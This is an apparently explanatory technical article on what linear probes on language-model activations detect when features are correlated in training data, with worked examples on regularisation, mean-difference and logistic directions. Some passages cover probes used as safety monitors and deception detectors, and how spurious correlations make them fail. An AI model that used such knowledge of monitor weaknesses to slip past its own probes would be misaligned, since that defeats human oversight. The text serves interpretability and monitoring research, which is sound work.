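# What linear probes detect when features are correlated in the training data

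## What is a linear probe, and what does it mean for features to be correlated?

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activations of a neural network to detect some property of the input. Suppose someone wants a probe that distinguishes computer code from ordinary prose inside a language model. They train it on part of a collection of labelled texts and find that it is right nearly every time on the rest. But all the code in the collection has Spanish names and comments, while all the prose is in English. The probe may have learned to detect code, Spanish, or some mixture of the two, since the labels fit all of these possibilities. Which one it learns depends partly on the training procedure and partly on the geometry of the activations.

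### How a linear probe works

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token. That vector is the activation. For a property of a whole text, researchers often average the token activations into a single vector, and the word "activation" covers this pooled vector too. They leave the network itself frozen and train only the probe, which consists of a weight vector w, with one number per coordinate of the activation, and an intercept w₀. Its score for an activation x is

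score = w·x + w₀

where w·x is the inner product: multiply matching coordinates and add up the results. A positive score means "code" in the example and a negative score means "prose". Any part of x perpendicular to w has no effect on the score.

The usual way to choose w is logistic regression. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, describe logistic regression on one layer as the baseline method for monitoring a model through its activations. Logistic regression treats the score as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the positive class's probability to the negative class's. Log-odds are measured in nats. A score of 0 nats means even odds, and a score of 2 nats means odds of about 7.4 to 1, or a probability of 88%. With labels y of +1 and −1, training minimizes the average of log(1 + e^(−m)) over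 w and w₀, where m is y times the score and is positive whenever the probe is right.

If some plane separates the two classes completely, no choice of w and w₀ minimizes the loss, because doubling the w and w₀ of that plane doubles every m and lowers the loss. For a text with m = 2, the loss falls from 0.13 to 0.02. When activations have many more coordinates than there are training examples, some plane will separate the texts under almost any labelling, even a meaningless one. For example, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained honesty probes on a few hundred responses from Llama-3.3-70B, whose activations have 8,192 coordinates.

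Researchers therefore add an L2 penalty, a term proportional to the squared length of w. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, write the objective as the average logistic loss plus τ|w|², where τ sets the strength of the penalty and the intercept is not penalised. (Ridge regression adds the same kind of penalty to a squared-error loss, with strength λ.) Such penalties are routine in AI safety research. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a strength of 10 on activations rescaled to mean zero and unit variance, a setting it takes from the deception probes of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation.

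We can also choose w without optimisation, by subtracting the mean activation of the negative class from that of the positive class. This difference is the class-mean difference, Δμ, and a probe with w = Δμ is a mean-difference probe. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, call it a mass-mean probe and use it to look for a direction in activation space that represents truth.

The within-class covariance, Σ, measures how much activations scatter around their class means. It contains the variances and covariances that remain after subtracting each activation's class mean. The variance of the probe's scores among texts with the same label is wᵀΣw. A direction can have a large class-mean difference and still make a poor probe if the scatter along it is larger.

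Researchers commonly evaluate a trained probe by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, 1 is a perfect ranking, and a value below 0.5 means the probe tends to score negative examples above positive ones. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold used to separate the classes.

### Where probes came from and what they are for

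Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced probes to find where in a network information about a given factor becomes available to a linear classifier. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. At each layer of an image classifier, they fitted a separate linear classifier to the image labels, and they blocked its training signal from flowing back so that the probe could not alter the network. Fitting such a classifier is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum. In ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer measured, and it rarely rose from one probe to the next.

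A correlated feature can make even that modest use unreliable. If Spanish and code always occur together in the data, a probe for code will be very accurate even on a layer that encodes the text's language and nothing about code.

Probe errors matter more now that companies use probes as detectors on live traffic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes for detecting cyber-attack requests in prompts to Google's Gemini models, and reports that this work informed the probes Google has put into user-facing versions. The monitored model already computes its activations, so the only extra computation is running the probe, and the paper's best probes were over 10,000 times cheaper than asking a language model to judge each prompt. The paper also reports that probes lose accuracy when inputs differ from the training data, for instance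 when a probe trained on short prompts is given very long ones. In this domain, malicious intent is correlated with the topic of hacking, but people who defend systems also make requests about hacking. Kramár and colleagues added "hard negatives", benign prompts close to the harmful ones, to the training set, which gives the probe examples that share the topic but not the intent.

Correlations can appear in training data unintentionally. Tyagi and Heimersheim had too few positive examples for a spam detector, so they had a language model write more. Doubling the positives this way improved the probes, but multiplying them by ten or twenty made them worse. They suspect that the probes began to fit the style of the generated text. They did not test this explanation directly, but it is what one would expect when generated text and spam go together in most of the training set.

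### The grid of four cells

Two binary features make four combinations. In the running example, the training data fill two of them, which lie on the diagonal of this grid:

| | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|
| **Code** | training data, label +1 | conflict cell |
| **Prose** | conflict cell | training data, label −1 |

The two remaining cells, English code and Spanish prose, are the conflict cells. Each contains one feature but not the other, so a probe that detects code and a probe that detects Spanish must produce opposite outputs. Holstege and colleagues divide their data into the same four groups, by label and accompanying attribute, and report accuracy on the worst group as well as overall.

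Let s be +1 for code and −1 for prose, and let t be +1 for Spanish and −1 for English. On the diagonal, s = t for every text, and both equal the label. The rules "positive if code" and "positive if Spanish" therefore give identical answers on the whole training set, and any loss computed from answers and labels is the same for both. Holding out a fifth of the data doesn't distinguish the rules, because the held-out texts come from the same two cells and both rules score 100% on them too. Only texts from the conflict cells distinguish them. On those texts, a perfect language detector scored as a code detector has an accuracy of 0% and an AUROC of 0.

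High accuracy on held-out data is thus weak evidence about what a probe detects, even when the data isn't contrived. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that linear probes for a concept often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that help predict the concept but are not causally necessary for it.

The correlation need not be perfect. Let ρ be the correlation between s and t. When both features are balanced, ρ is the share of texts where they agree minus the share where they disagree. In a simulation by Holstege and colleagues, the two features agree 90% of the time, so ρ = 0.8 and about 100 of the 1,000 training examples fall in the conflict cells.

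### The additive model

To say more than "the labels don't settle it", one needs an assumption about how the two features appear in the activations. The simplest is that each one adds a fixed vector:

x = b + s·a + t·c + noise

Here b is a baseline, a is the feature vector of the intended feature (code), and c is the feature vector of its companion (Spanish). Because s goes from −1 for prose to +1 for code, a is half the change in the mean activation when prose becomes code and the language stays fixed. The noise has mean zero and variance σ² in every direction, and it represents all other differences between texts. The assumption is a two-feature version of the linear representation hypothesis, which *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) states as the claim that an activation is approximately a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the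 value of its feature. Real activations fit this assumption only roughly, since the effect of one feature can depend on another and the noise is rarely equal in all directions.

On the diagonal s = t, so under this model the mean score of a text is s(w·a + w·c), apart from constants. The ambiguity arises because the training data constrain the sum of w·a and w·c, while the mean score on the conflict cells depends on their difference.

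In a two-dimensional example with a = (1, 0), c = (0, 1), b = 0 and σ² = 1, one probe has weights (3, 1) and another has weights (1, 3), and neither has an intercept. Spanish code has mean activation (1, 1), and both probes give it a mean score of 4. Both give English prose a mean score of −4. The weight vectors have the same length, so the noise gives both sets of scores the same standard deviation, about 3.2. In expectation, both probes are 90% accurate on the training distribution, with an AUROC of 0.96, and they have the same logistic loss and L2 penalty. More data from the diagonal would never distinguish the two probes. But English code has mean activation (1, −1), so the first probe gives it a mean score of +2 and the second gives it −2. When used to detect code on the conflict cells, the first probe is 74% accurate and the second is 26% accurate.

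A third weight vector, (2, 2), also gives mean scores of 4 and −4 on the training cells, but it is shorter than the other two, so its penalty is lower. The penalty can therefore differ between probes that have the same mean scores on the training cells. The mean score of (2, 2) on each conflict cell is 0.

### Two meanings of "correlated"

People use the phrase "correlated features" for two different situations. One is a fact about the data: code and Spanish tend to occur in the same texts, as measured by ρ. The other is a fact about the network: the vectors a and c point partly the same way, so that their inner product a·c is not zero. Here "correlated" will refer only to the data, and feature vectors with a non-zero inner product will be "overlapping". Either can hold without the other, as two small examples show:

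| | Correlated, no overlap | Overlapping, no correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Feature vectors | a = (1, 0), c = (0, 1) | a = (1, 0), c = (0.6, 0.8) |
| ρ | 1 | 0 |
| a·c | 0 | 0.6 |
| Class-mean difference Δμ | (2, 2) | (2, 0) |
| Variation within a class | noise | noise, plus c for Spanish and −c for English |

When two features are perfectly correlated and their vectors are perpendicular, the difference between the class means includes the correlated feature as well as the one being probed for. Code and prose differ on average by (2, 2). Half of that difference comes from language, which never varies within a class.

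When the features are independent but their vectors overlap, the four cells of the grid hold equal numbers of texts. The contributions of Spanish and English cancel in each class mean, so Δμ is exactly 2a. But language varies within each class, and because c has a positive component along a, it shifts the scores. Along a, Spanish code averages 1.6 and English code 0.4, even though a text's language gives no information about whether it is code. Marks and Tegmark illustrate the same situation with truth and an unrelated feature, as a case where logistic regression and the class-mean difference give different directions.

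Two features can share neurons even when their directions don't overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of two features that each occupy one neuron. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular, so a linear probe can read either one without interference. Overlap becomes unavoidable when a network represents more features than it has dimensions, as with five directions in a plane.

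In trained networks, the two situations tend to occur together. Prieto and colleagues studied autoencoders, networks that learn to compress an input and reconstruct it, on records of which words occur in passages of Wikipedia. When the compression was tight, or when training kept the weights small, words that occur together received overlapping directions, so the presence of "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". In a smaller test with twelve correlated features, the overlaps disappeared once the autoencoder had twelve dimensions, though the features were as correlated as before. Correlations in the network's own training data shaped these directions, whereas the ρ that matters for a probe is the one in the probe's training set, which is usually different and much smaller. Whoever builds the probe can change ρ by adding English code and Spanish prose, but can't change the angle between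 a and c, which was fixed when the network was trained.

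## When does a regularised probe point along the difference between class means?

In the two-dimensional example, the penalty favoured the weight vector (2, 2), which is exactly the class-mean difference Δμ, over (3, 1) and (1, 3). More generally, a strong enough L2 penalty turns any logistic probe with a fitted intercept towards Δμ, whatever the data look like. Under a weak penalty, such as the usual software defaults, the probe can point in a quite different direction.

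### The strong-penalty limit

The objective is the average of log(1 + e^(−m)) over n training examples, plus τ|w|². The slope of log(1 + e^(−m)) with respect to m is −r, where r = 1/(1 + e^m) is the probability that the probe assigns to the wrong label. It is 0.5 for a text with m = 0, 0.007 for a text with m = 5, and 0.88 for a text that the probe gets wrong with m = −2. Since m is y times (w·x + w₀), setting the gradient with respect to w to zero gives

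w = (1/(2τn)) Σ rᵢyᵢxᵢ

The weight vector is therefore a weighted sum of the training activations, with positives added and negatives subtracted. Each activation's weight is proportional to how badly the probe fits it. The same step for the intercept gives Σ rᵢyᵢ = 0, so the positives and negatives have equal total weight.

Now let τ grow. The probe with w = 0 and w₀ = 0 has a loss of log 2, about 0.69, and the best probe can't do worse, so τ|w|² is at most 0.69 and w must shrink towards zero. With balanced classes w₀ goes to zero as well. Every score then approaches 0 nats, and every r approaches one half. The sum becomes half of n/2 copies of the positive mean minus half of n/2 copies of the negative mean, and

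w → Δμ/(8τ)

Texts that are easy for the probe to classify now count the same as texts that are hard, as they do in an average.

The formula for w also shows how large τ must be. Let D be the largest distance between a positive and a negative training example. Because the two classes carry equal total weight, the length of w is at most D/(4τ), and the scores of two texts from opposite classes differ by at most D²/(4τ) nats. Once τ is many times D²/4, all the scores are nearly equal and the limit holds. The direction often settles at a smaller τ than this bound requires.

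### Unequal classes and missing intercepts

Suppose only 10% of the texts are positive. With w close to zero, the intercept alone has to match the class proportions, so it goes to log(0.1/0.9), about −2.2 nats. Each positive then has r = 0.9 and each negative r = 0.1, which exactly makes up for there being nine times as many negatives. In general, if p is the share of positives,

w → p(1 − p)Δμ/(2τ)

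The imbalance changes the length of w but not its direction. The probe classifies every text as negative, which gives a misleading accuracy of 90%, but its AUROC is the same as the mean-difference probe's.

Leaving out the intercept does more damage. Every r still goes to one half, but nothing now balances the two classes, and w approaches [pμ₊ − (1 − p)μ₋]/(4τ), where μ₊ and μ₋ are the class means. Writing μ̄ for the mean of all the activations, the bracket equals

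(2p − 1)μ̄ + 2p(1 − p)Δμ

so the overall mean leaks into the probe unless the classes are balanced. Take 60% positives, a Δμ of length 2 and a perpendicular μ̄ of length 20. The first term has length 4 and the second 0.96, and the cosine between the probe and Δμ is only 0.23. (The cosine of two vectors is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths, so 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.) A slight imbalance has turned the probe into one that mostly measures how far an activation extends along the average activation.

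With exactly balanced classes, the first term vanishes and w points along Δμ, but the threshold is still at the origin. If the two classes average 10 and 8 along Δμ, both get positive scores, although the second should get negative ones. When the penalty is weaker, training reduces these errors by rotating w away from Δμ. Subtracting the overall mean from the activations before training removes both problems.

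### The ridge path

Between a strong penalty and none, the scatter within the classes starts to matter. Ridge regression shows this most cleanly, because its solution has a closed form. It minimises the average of (y − score)² plus λ|w|². For balanced classes, the total covariance of the activations is the within-class covariance plus a part due to the gap between the means, Σ + ΔμΔμᵀ/4, and the covariance between activations and labels is Δμ/2. Setting the gradient to zero gives

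(Σ + ΔμΔμᵀ/4 + λI)w = Δμ/2

The middle term applied to w is just the number Δμ·w/4 times the vector Δμ. Moving it to the right-hand side leaves (Σ + λI)w equal to some number times Δμ, and that number is positive. Hence

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

This holds exactly for any sample, provided the probe includes a fitted intercept and Σ and Δμ are computed from that same sample. Unequal class sizes change only the constant factor in front.

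At λ = 0 the formula becomes Σ⁻¹Δμ, the direction of linear discriminant analysis. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) explains that this method looks for the direction with the largest ratio of between-class to within-class variance. It gives less weight to directions in which texts of the same class differ a lot. When λ is large, λI dominates Σ, and w points along Δμ. At intermediate values, the ridge solution divides the component of Δμ along each principal direction of Σ by v + λ, where v is the within-class variance in that direction, so λ is large or small relative to these variances.

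With Σ = diag(9, 1) and Δμ = (1, 1), the class means differ by the same amount in both coordinates, but the first coordinate is noisier. The values in the AUROC column hold if the noise is normally distributed and Σ and Δμ are known exactly.

| λ | w proportional to | Cosine with Δμ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 9) | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 1 | (1, 5) | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| 10 | (11, 19) | 0.97 | 0.71 |
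| 100 | (101, 109) | 0.999 | 0.68 |

The penalty lowers accuracy here because the probe no longer uses information about which coordinate is noisy. With few examples, the penalty can instead raise accuracy, because the estimate of Σ is then poor and inverting it amplifies its errors.

If the noise is equal in all directions, Σ = σ²I. Linear discriminant analysis then gives the same direction as the difference between class means, as Braun notes, and λ changes only the length of w. This is the case under the additive model with perfectly correlated features, where only the noise contributes to Σ.

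Logistic regression follows the same path under stronger assumptions. Suppose both classes are normally distributed with the same Σ, and there are far more examples than dimensions. For normal variables, the covariance between a function of the score and the activation is Σw times the function's average slope. Applying this to the sum Σ rᵢyᵢxᵢ turns the equation for w into 2τw = AΔμ − BΣw, where A is a positive number and B is the average of r(1 − r) over the training set. Solving for w gives

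w ∝ (Σ + (2τ/B)I)⁻¹Δμ

So a logistic probe with penalty τ has the same direction as a ridge probe with λ = 2τ/B. Since r(1 − r) is never more than 1/4, λ is at least 8τ. If the predicted probabilities are close to 0 or 1 for nearly every text, B is tiny and λ is far larger. A penalty that looks negligible can therefore change the probe's direction when the classes are well separated.

Real activations are not normally distributed, but treating them as if they were may be a good enough approximation. *Learning Gaussian Mixtures with Generalised Linear Models* (2021) derives exact formulas for linear classifiers on normally distributed clusters in high dimensions, and finds that the formulas match the learning curves of binary classifiers on real data well. However, matching the classifiers' error rates is a weaker test of the approximation than matching their directions.

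### When the penalty vanishes

The formula with Σ⁻¹ assumes that the logistic loss has a minimum without the penalty, but it has none when a plane separates the training data. With a tiny τ, w can then be very long, which makes the margins m large and r close to e^(−m). If the texts nearest the plane have m = 10 and the others have m = 20, each of the nearest counts about 22,000 times as much as each of the others. As τ approaches zero, only the nearest texts count, and the probe becomes the max-margin classifier. Holstege and colleagues credit this result to Rosset and colleagues (2003).

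The max-margin direction can be far from the class-mean difference. Suppose the positive class has nine texts at (1, 2) and one at (1, −2), and the negative class is its mirror image, with nine at (−1, −2) and one at (−1, 2). The max-margin direction is (1, 0), along which every text lies at distance 1 from the boundary. The class-mean difference is (2, 3.2), whose cosine with (1, 0) is 0.53, and a mean-difference probe misclassifies the texts at (1, −2) and (−1, 2). Replacing each nine with nine thousand would move the class-mean difference further from the max-margin direction, which would not change.

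Gradient descent without any penalty converges to the same max-margin direction, as Soudry and colleagues showed in 2018. From w = 0 and w₀ = 0, with balanced classes, every r is one half, and the first step of size η takes w to ηΔμ/4. Training then moves the probe from the class-mean difference towards the max-margin direction, so stopping early acts much like a penalty. Convergence is slow because the gradient shrinks as e^(−m), so the margins grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The error in direction falls about as the inverse of that logarithm, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it. A probe trained "without regularisation" for a few hundred steps is therefore still partway from the class-mean difference to the max-margin direction.

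*Probing the Probes* also reports that Adam, which rescales each coordinate's gradient by its recent size, gives markedly different weights from plain stochastic gradient descent on the same separable data. Adam's weights tended to fall into two clumps. One possible reason is that Adam's first step moves every coordinate by the same amount, up or down, so the probe starts along the vector of signs of Δμ rather than along Δμ. If the coordinates of Δμ are normally distributed, those two directions have a cosine of about 0.80.

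### When the two limits agree

The clearest results on how these two limits relate come from support vector machines (SVMs). An SVM replaces the logistic loss with max(0, 1 − m), which is zero for any text with a margin m of at least 1 and rises linearly as the margin falls below 1. It minimises ½|w|² plus C times the summed loss, so a small C means strong regularisation. Its solution is also a weighted sum of training examples, but no weight can exceed C, and examples with a margin above 1 get zero weight. The examples with non-zero weight are called support vectors.

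*Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (Carmichael and Marron, 2017) proves that for balanced classes the SVM direction is exactly Δμ whenever C is below 4/(nD²). As C shrinks, the margin widens until it contains every example, and every example then has the maximum weight. If the objective is written as an average loss plus τ|w|², the condition becomes τ > D²/8, which doesn't depend on the number of examples. If the classes are separable with a gap of G between them, every C above 2/G² gives exactly the max-margin classifier. Logistic regression only approaches these two limits, because r varies smoothly with the margin.

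The two losses also weight examples differently when the classes are unequal in size. The logistic probe gives each example in the larger class a smaller weight. An SVM with a small C gives every example in the smaller class the full weight C, and must then leave out or discount part of the larger class because the total weight of each class has to be the same. Carmichael and Marron call the result a "cropped" mean difference. They also show that when C is below half of their general threshold of 2/(n₁D²), where n₁ is the size of the larger class, the intercept shifts so far that the SVM assigns all the training data to the larger class, even if that class has only one more example. Tuning C by accuracy would reject these probes even when their direction is good, while tuning by AUROC would keep some of them.

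The max-margin direction can come close to Δμ when there are many more dimensions than examples. With n training examples in d dimensions, and n no larger than d + 1, there are directions along which all the positives have one score and all the negatives have another. Earlier work calls this "data piling". Of these directions, the one that puts the two scores furthest apart is what remains of Δμ after removing its component in the space spanned by the examples' deviations from their class means. Building on the data-piling work, Carmichael and Marron prove that the max-margin direction equals this one exactly when the latter also joins a weighted average of the positives to a weighted average of the negatives, in which case every example lies on the margin.

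For noise of equal variance in every direction, one can work out how much of Δμ the removal costs. The deviations span n − 2 random directions out of d, and the class means are independent of them, so on average the squared cosine between Δμ and the piling direction is

1 − (n − 2)/d

With 100 examples in 4,096 dimensions, the cosine is about 0.99. With 1,000 examples it is about 0.87.

Whether all the examples end up on the margin also depends on n and d. In high dimensions, the noise vectors of different examples are nearly perpendicular, so an equal weighting gives every example nearly the same margin. The margins differ by about √(n/d) in relative terms, and the largest of n such deviations is about √(2 log n) times that. All the examples keep positive weights as long as this largest deviation stays below 1, which means roughly d > 2n log n, provided the classes are not extremely far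 apart. For 100 examples, that requires about 920 dimensions, which all but the smallest current language models have. For 1,000 examples, it requires nearly 14,000, so at 4,096 dimensions some examples get zero weight and the hardest ones begin to dominate.

These numbers are optimistic for real networks, where the noise is much larger in some directions than in others. A better value to use for d is roughly the effective dimension (tr Σ)²/tr(Σ²), where tr Σ is the total within-class variance and tr(Σ²) is the sum of the squared variances along the principal directions. If one direction carries half of the variance, the effective dimension is below 4, however many coordinates the activations have.

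The image-network experiments in *Probing the Probes* are consistent with this. On average over 148 concepts, the unpenalised logistic direction was approximately identical to the class-mean difference with 10 training points and clearly different with 50. The probed layer of ResNet-50 has about 100,000 coordinates, so equal noise in every direction would have kept the cosine between the two above 0.999 in both cases. The most likely explanation is that most of the noise lies in a few directions, which 50 images are enough to reveal.

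### What counts as a strong penalty in practice

Scikit-learn, the standard Python library for training such probes, uses the same convention as the SVM above: ½|w|² plus C times the summed logistic loss. Dividing by nC turns the sum into an average and gives

τ = 1/(2nC)

With 1,000 examples, the default C = 1 therefore gives τ = 0.0005. With 100 examples, the same C gives a penalty ten times as strong, so adding data while holding C fixed changes the probe's direction as well as its precision. If the strength of 10 in Apollo Research's deception probes means C = 1/10, then τ is 0.005 with 1,000 examples.

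These values are far from the limit. If standardised activations have 4,096 coordinates and the class means typically differ by 0.2 standard deviations in each, the squared length of Δμ is about 164. Under w = Δμ/(8τ), the mean scores of the two classes then differ by 20.5/τ nats. The limit requires this gap to be small. Reducing it to 0.1 nats requires τ of about 200, or C = 0.0000024 on 1,000 examples, which makes the regularisation about 400,000 times stronger than the default.

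A probe's direction may be close to Δμ long before that, since it is enough for the equivalent λ to exceed the within-class variances that matter. With τ = 0.0005 and a typical margin of 7 nats, B is about 0.0009 and the equivalent λ is about 1.1. That is enough to change how the probe treats directions with a variance below 1, and has little effect on those with a variance of 50. (With fewer examples than dimensions the formula is only a rough guide, because the margins on the training set are then partly an artefact of fitting it.)

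In the strong-penalty limit, the trained probe's predicted probabilities on the training data are all close to the share of positives, which is easy to check. If they cluster near 0 and 1, the probe is far from that limit, and any agreement with Δμ has some other cause.

### Agreement in language models

Evidence from language models is mostly indirect, because the studies compare how well the directions separate texts instead of measuring the angle between them. Two probes with the same direction have the same AUROC on every test set, so a difference in AUROC shows that the directions differ. Equal AUROCs are only weak evidence that the directions are the same.

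Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained logistic regression and mean-difference probes to tell correct from incorrect answers to medical exam questions. They used four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, with C = 1 and 800 training examples written in textbook style, so τ was about 0.0006. Many of the probabilities were near 0 or 1, especially in other writing styles. Averaged over models and styles, the two probes performed almost equally, with an AUROC of 0.721 for logistic regression and 0.724 for the mean difference.

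The average hides a real difference. On terse clinical notes, a style absent from the training set, the mean-difference probe did better in all four models, by 0.07 on average on held-out facts. The contrast was sharper when they read the activations at the first token of the answer instead of the last token of the question:

| Test style, first answer token | Logistic regression | Mean difference |
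|---|---|---|
| Textbook (as in training) | 0.780 | 0.708 |
| Clinical notes | 0.566 | 0.685 |

The directions clearly differ, and the logistic one fits its training texts better. Mishra and colleagues suspect that the L2 penalty made the logistic probe overweight the textbook style, but too little penalty seems a more plausible cause. As derived above, a stronger penalty moves the probe towards the mean difference, which did better on the notes, and the penalty here was weak (τ = 0.0006). Retraining with C at 0.01 or 0.0001 would test this explanation.

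Braun made a related comparison in Llama 2-7B-Chat while studying when adding Δμ to a model's activations reliably changes its behaviour. For 36 datasets of multiple-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality, he measured how far apart the two classes lie, relative to their spread, along Δμ, the logistic direction and the linear discriminant analysis direction. Datasets with greater separation along the logistic direction also tended to have greater separation along each of the other two, but the correlation between those two was not statistically significant. This pattern would be expected if a logistic probe lies somewhere between the two ends of the ridge path.

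This support is weak, however, because Braun measured the separation on the same 1,000 activations he had used to fit the classifiers, which proves little in 4,096 dimensions. On several datasets the two classes overlapped heavily along Δμ and hardly at all along the fitted directions, but only a test on new activations would show how much of that advantage is real.

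## What happens when feature directions overlap but the features are independent?

A class-mean difference can recover a feature exactly and still make a poor probe. Suppose the text collection now has equal numbers of texts in all four cells, so code and Spanish are independent (ρ = 0), but their feature vectors overlap. Δμ then points exactly along the code feature, but the probe that best separates code from prose has a different direction.

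### Cancelling the interference

As in the earlier example of overlap, language cancels out of the class means and Δμ = 2a. Its variation within each class makes the within-class covariance σ²I + ccᵀ. Putting this into the ridge formula, w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ, and working out the inverse gives

w ∝ a − c(a·c)/(σ² + λ + |c|²)

The probe is the code vector minus a multiple of the Spanish vector. With w scaled as on the right-hand side, its response to language is

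w·c = (a·c)(σ² + λ)/(σ² + λ + |c|²)

Language has almost no effect on the score when the noise and the penalty are both small compared with |c|². When either is large, the subtracted term approaches zero and w approaches the direction of a.

In one example, a = (1, 0), c = (3, 3), b = 0 and there is almost no noise. The Spanish vector c is more than four times as long as the code vector a and lies at 45 degrees to it.

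| | Activation | Score with w = (1, 0) | Score with w = (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish code | (4, 3) | 4 | 1 |
| English code | (−2, −3) | −2 | 1 |
| Spanish prose | (2, 3) | 2 | −1 |
| English prose | (−4, −3) | −4 | −1 |

The mean-difference probe, with w along (1, 0), has an AUROC of 0.75. It misclassifies English code and Spanish prose, the texts with t = −s, which make up half of the collection. The other probe is perpendicular to c and classifies every text correctly.

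For the ridge probe, the formula gives w ∝ (9 + λ, −9), and a text with t = −s gets a score proportional to s(9 − 2λ). The probe therefore classifies every text correctly when λ is below 4.5, and above 4.5 it misclassifies the same half of the texts as the mean-difference probe. Its cosine with the code vector rises with λ, from 0.71 at λ = 0 to 0.83 at λ = 4.5 and 0.99 at λ = 45, so the ridge probes that classify every text correctly are less aligned with the code vector than those that fail on half. An unpenalised logistic probe ends up at (1, −1), the same direction as the ridge probe at λ = 0, because this is the max-margin direction for these four points.

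Milder overlap does less harm. Without noise, the mean-difference probe makes errors only if |a·c| exceeds |a|², that is, if the companion's projection onto a is longer than a itself. With the earlier c = (0.6, 0.8), the probe classifies every text correctly. Cancelling the interference also weakens the signal. A weight vector of length 1 perpendicular to c responds to code with a strength of 0.71, compared with 1 for a weight vector along a. If a and c were nearly parallel, hardly any signal would remain, and noise could easily obscure it.

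The mean difference has its own weakness in small samples, where independent features can correlate by chance. Among 100 texts, the correlation is typically about 0.1 in size, which shifts Δμ from its correct value of (2, 0) by about ±0.2c, here ±(0.6, 0.6).

### Extraction weights and activation patterns

Neuroscientists ran into this problem when they trained linear classifiers on brain recordings and read the weights as a map of where the brain does something. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes two kinds of vector. An extraction filter is a set of weights that recovers a signal from the measurements. An activation pattern describes how strongly, and with what sign, the signal appears in each measurement.

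In their simplest example, one channel records the signal plus a heartbeat and a second channel records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal, so the filter is (1, −1), which gives weight to the second channel even though it contains no signal. The pattern is (1, 0). This is the code-and-Spanish example with a shorter companion, c = (1, 1).

The uninformative channel can even get the larger weight. Haufe and colleagues construct two classes with means (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0) and correlated noise, for which the best weights are proportional to (1, 2). The weighted score has a correlation of 0.92 with the label, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone. They warn that a surgeon who used classifier weights to decide where to cut might remove the wrong tissue.

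For a single probe, the conversion from filter to pattern is

pattern = Σₓw/Var(w·x)

where Σₓ is the covariance of all the activations, both classes together. Each entry of the pattern is the covariance between one coordinate and the score, divided by the variance of the score. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* uses the matrix version of this formula to find which areas of the cortex contributed to a speech decoder's decisions. In the code example, Σₓ has rows (10, 9) and (9, 9), so the filter (1, −1) gives the pattern (1, 0), which is a.

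The conversion recovers a here because the probe has no penalty. With a penalty, Σₓw is proportional to (9 + 10λ, 9λ), whose cosine with a is 0.90 at λ = 1 and falls towards 0.74 as λ grows. Applying the conversion to a mean-difference probe would tilt its weight vector, which already matches the feature, towards Spanish. With labelled data the conversion is unnecessary, because Δμ is already the label's pattern up to a scale factor.

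### The case for mass-mean probing

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark apply the same reasoning to truth to justify mass-mean probes. They argue that the difference between the class means gives the truth direction, while the weight vector from logistic regression does not, because it tilts away from an overlapping feature.

To classify new examples from the same distribution as the training data, however, they multiply Δμ by Σ⁻¹. This gives linear discriminant analysis, and in the code example it turns (2, 0) into the direction (1, −1). They use plain Δμ on other datasets, where the covariance may differ. On large samples of normally distributed data with a shared Σ, unpenalised logistic regression also finds the corrected direction, so their method is no more accurate there. Its advantage is that the researcher has Δμ as a candidate feature vector as well as a classifier.

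Their main evidence is a causal comparison in LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B. They gave the models statements such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'" and asked for a verdict of TRUE or FALSE. Meanwhile they added a probe's direction to the activations at the end of a false statement, or subtracted it for a true one. An effect of 0 means that the verdict didn't change, and an effect of 1 means that the model treated false statements as it normally treats true ones, or the reverse. The probes came from four training sets about cities and the sizes of numbers. Averaging over these sets and both kinds of intervention gives:

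| | Logistic regression | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 0.79 | 0.83 |

The mean difference had a larger effect in 14 of the 16 comparisons, but nearly all of its advantage came from the smaller model.

The two vectors also differed in length. Marks and Tegmark scaled each one so that adding it would give the average false statement the probe score of the average true one. For a logistic probe, this makes the vector the projection of Δμ onto w, with length |Δμ| times the cosine between them. The logistic vector was therefore shorter whenever the two directions differed, and with a cosine of 0.3 it would have been less than a third as long. Repeating the experiment with vectors of equal length would show how much of the gap is due to direction.

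A large steering effect on a model's verdicts about truth is not enough to show that a vector represents truth. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on non-factual text in which the last token was either the most likely continuation or the hundredth most likely. These probes were poor at telling true statements from false ones, yet in the 13B model, the mean difference from the same dataset had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 on verdicts about truth. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the strong correlation between truth and probability in the test statements may be responsible, but they leave the question open.

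### What follows for steering

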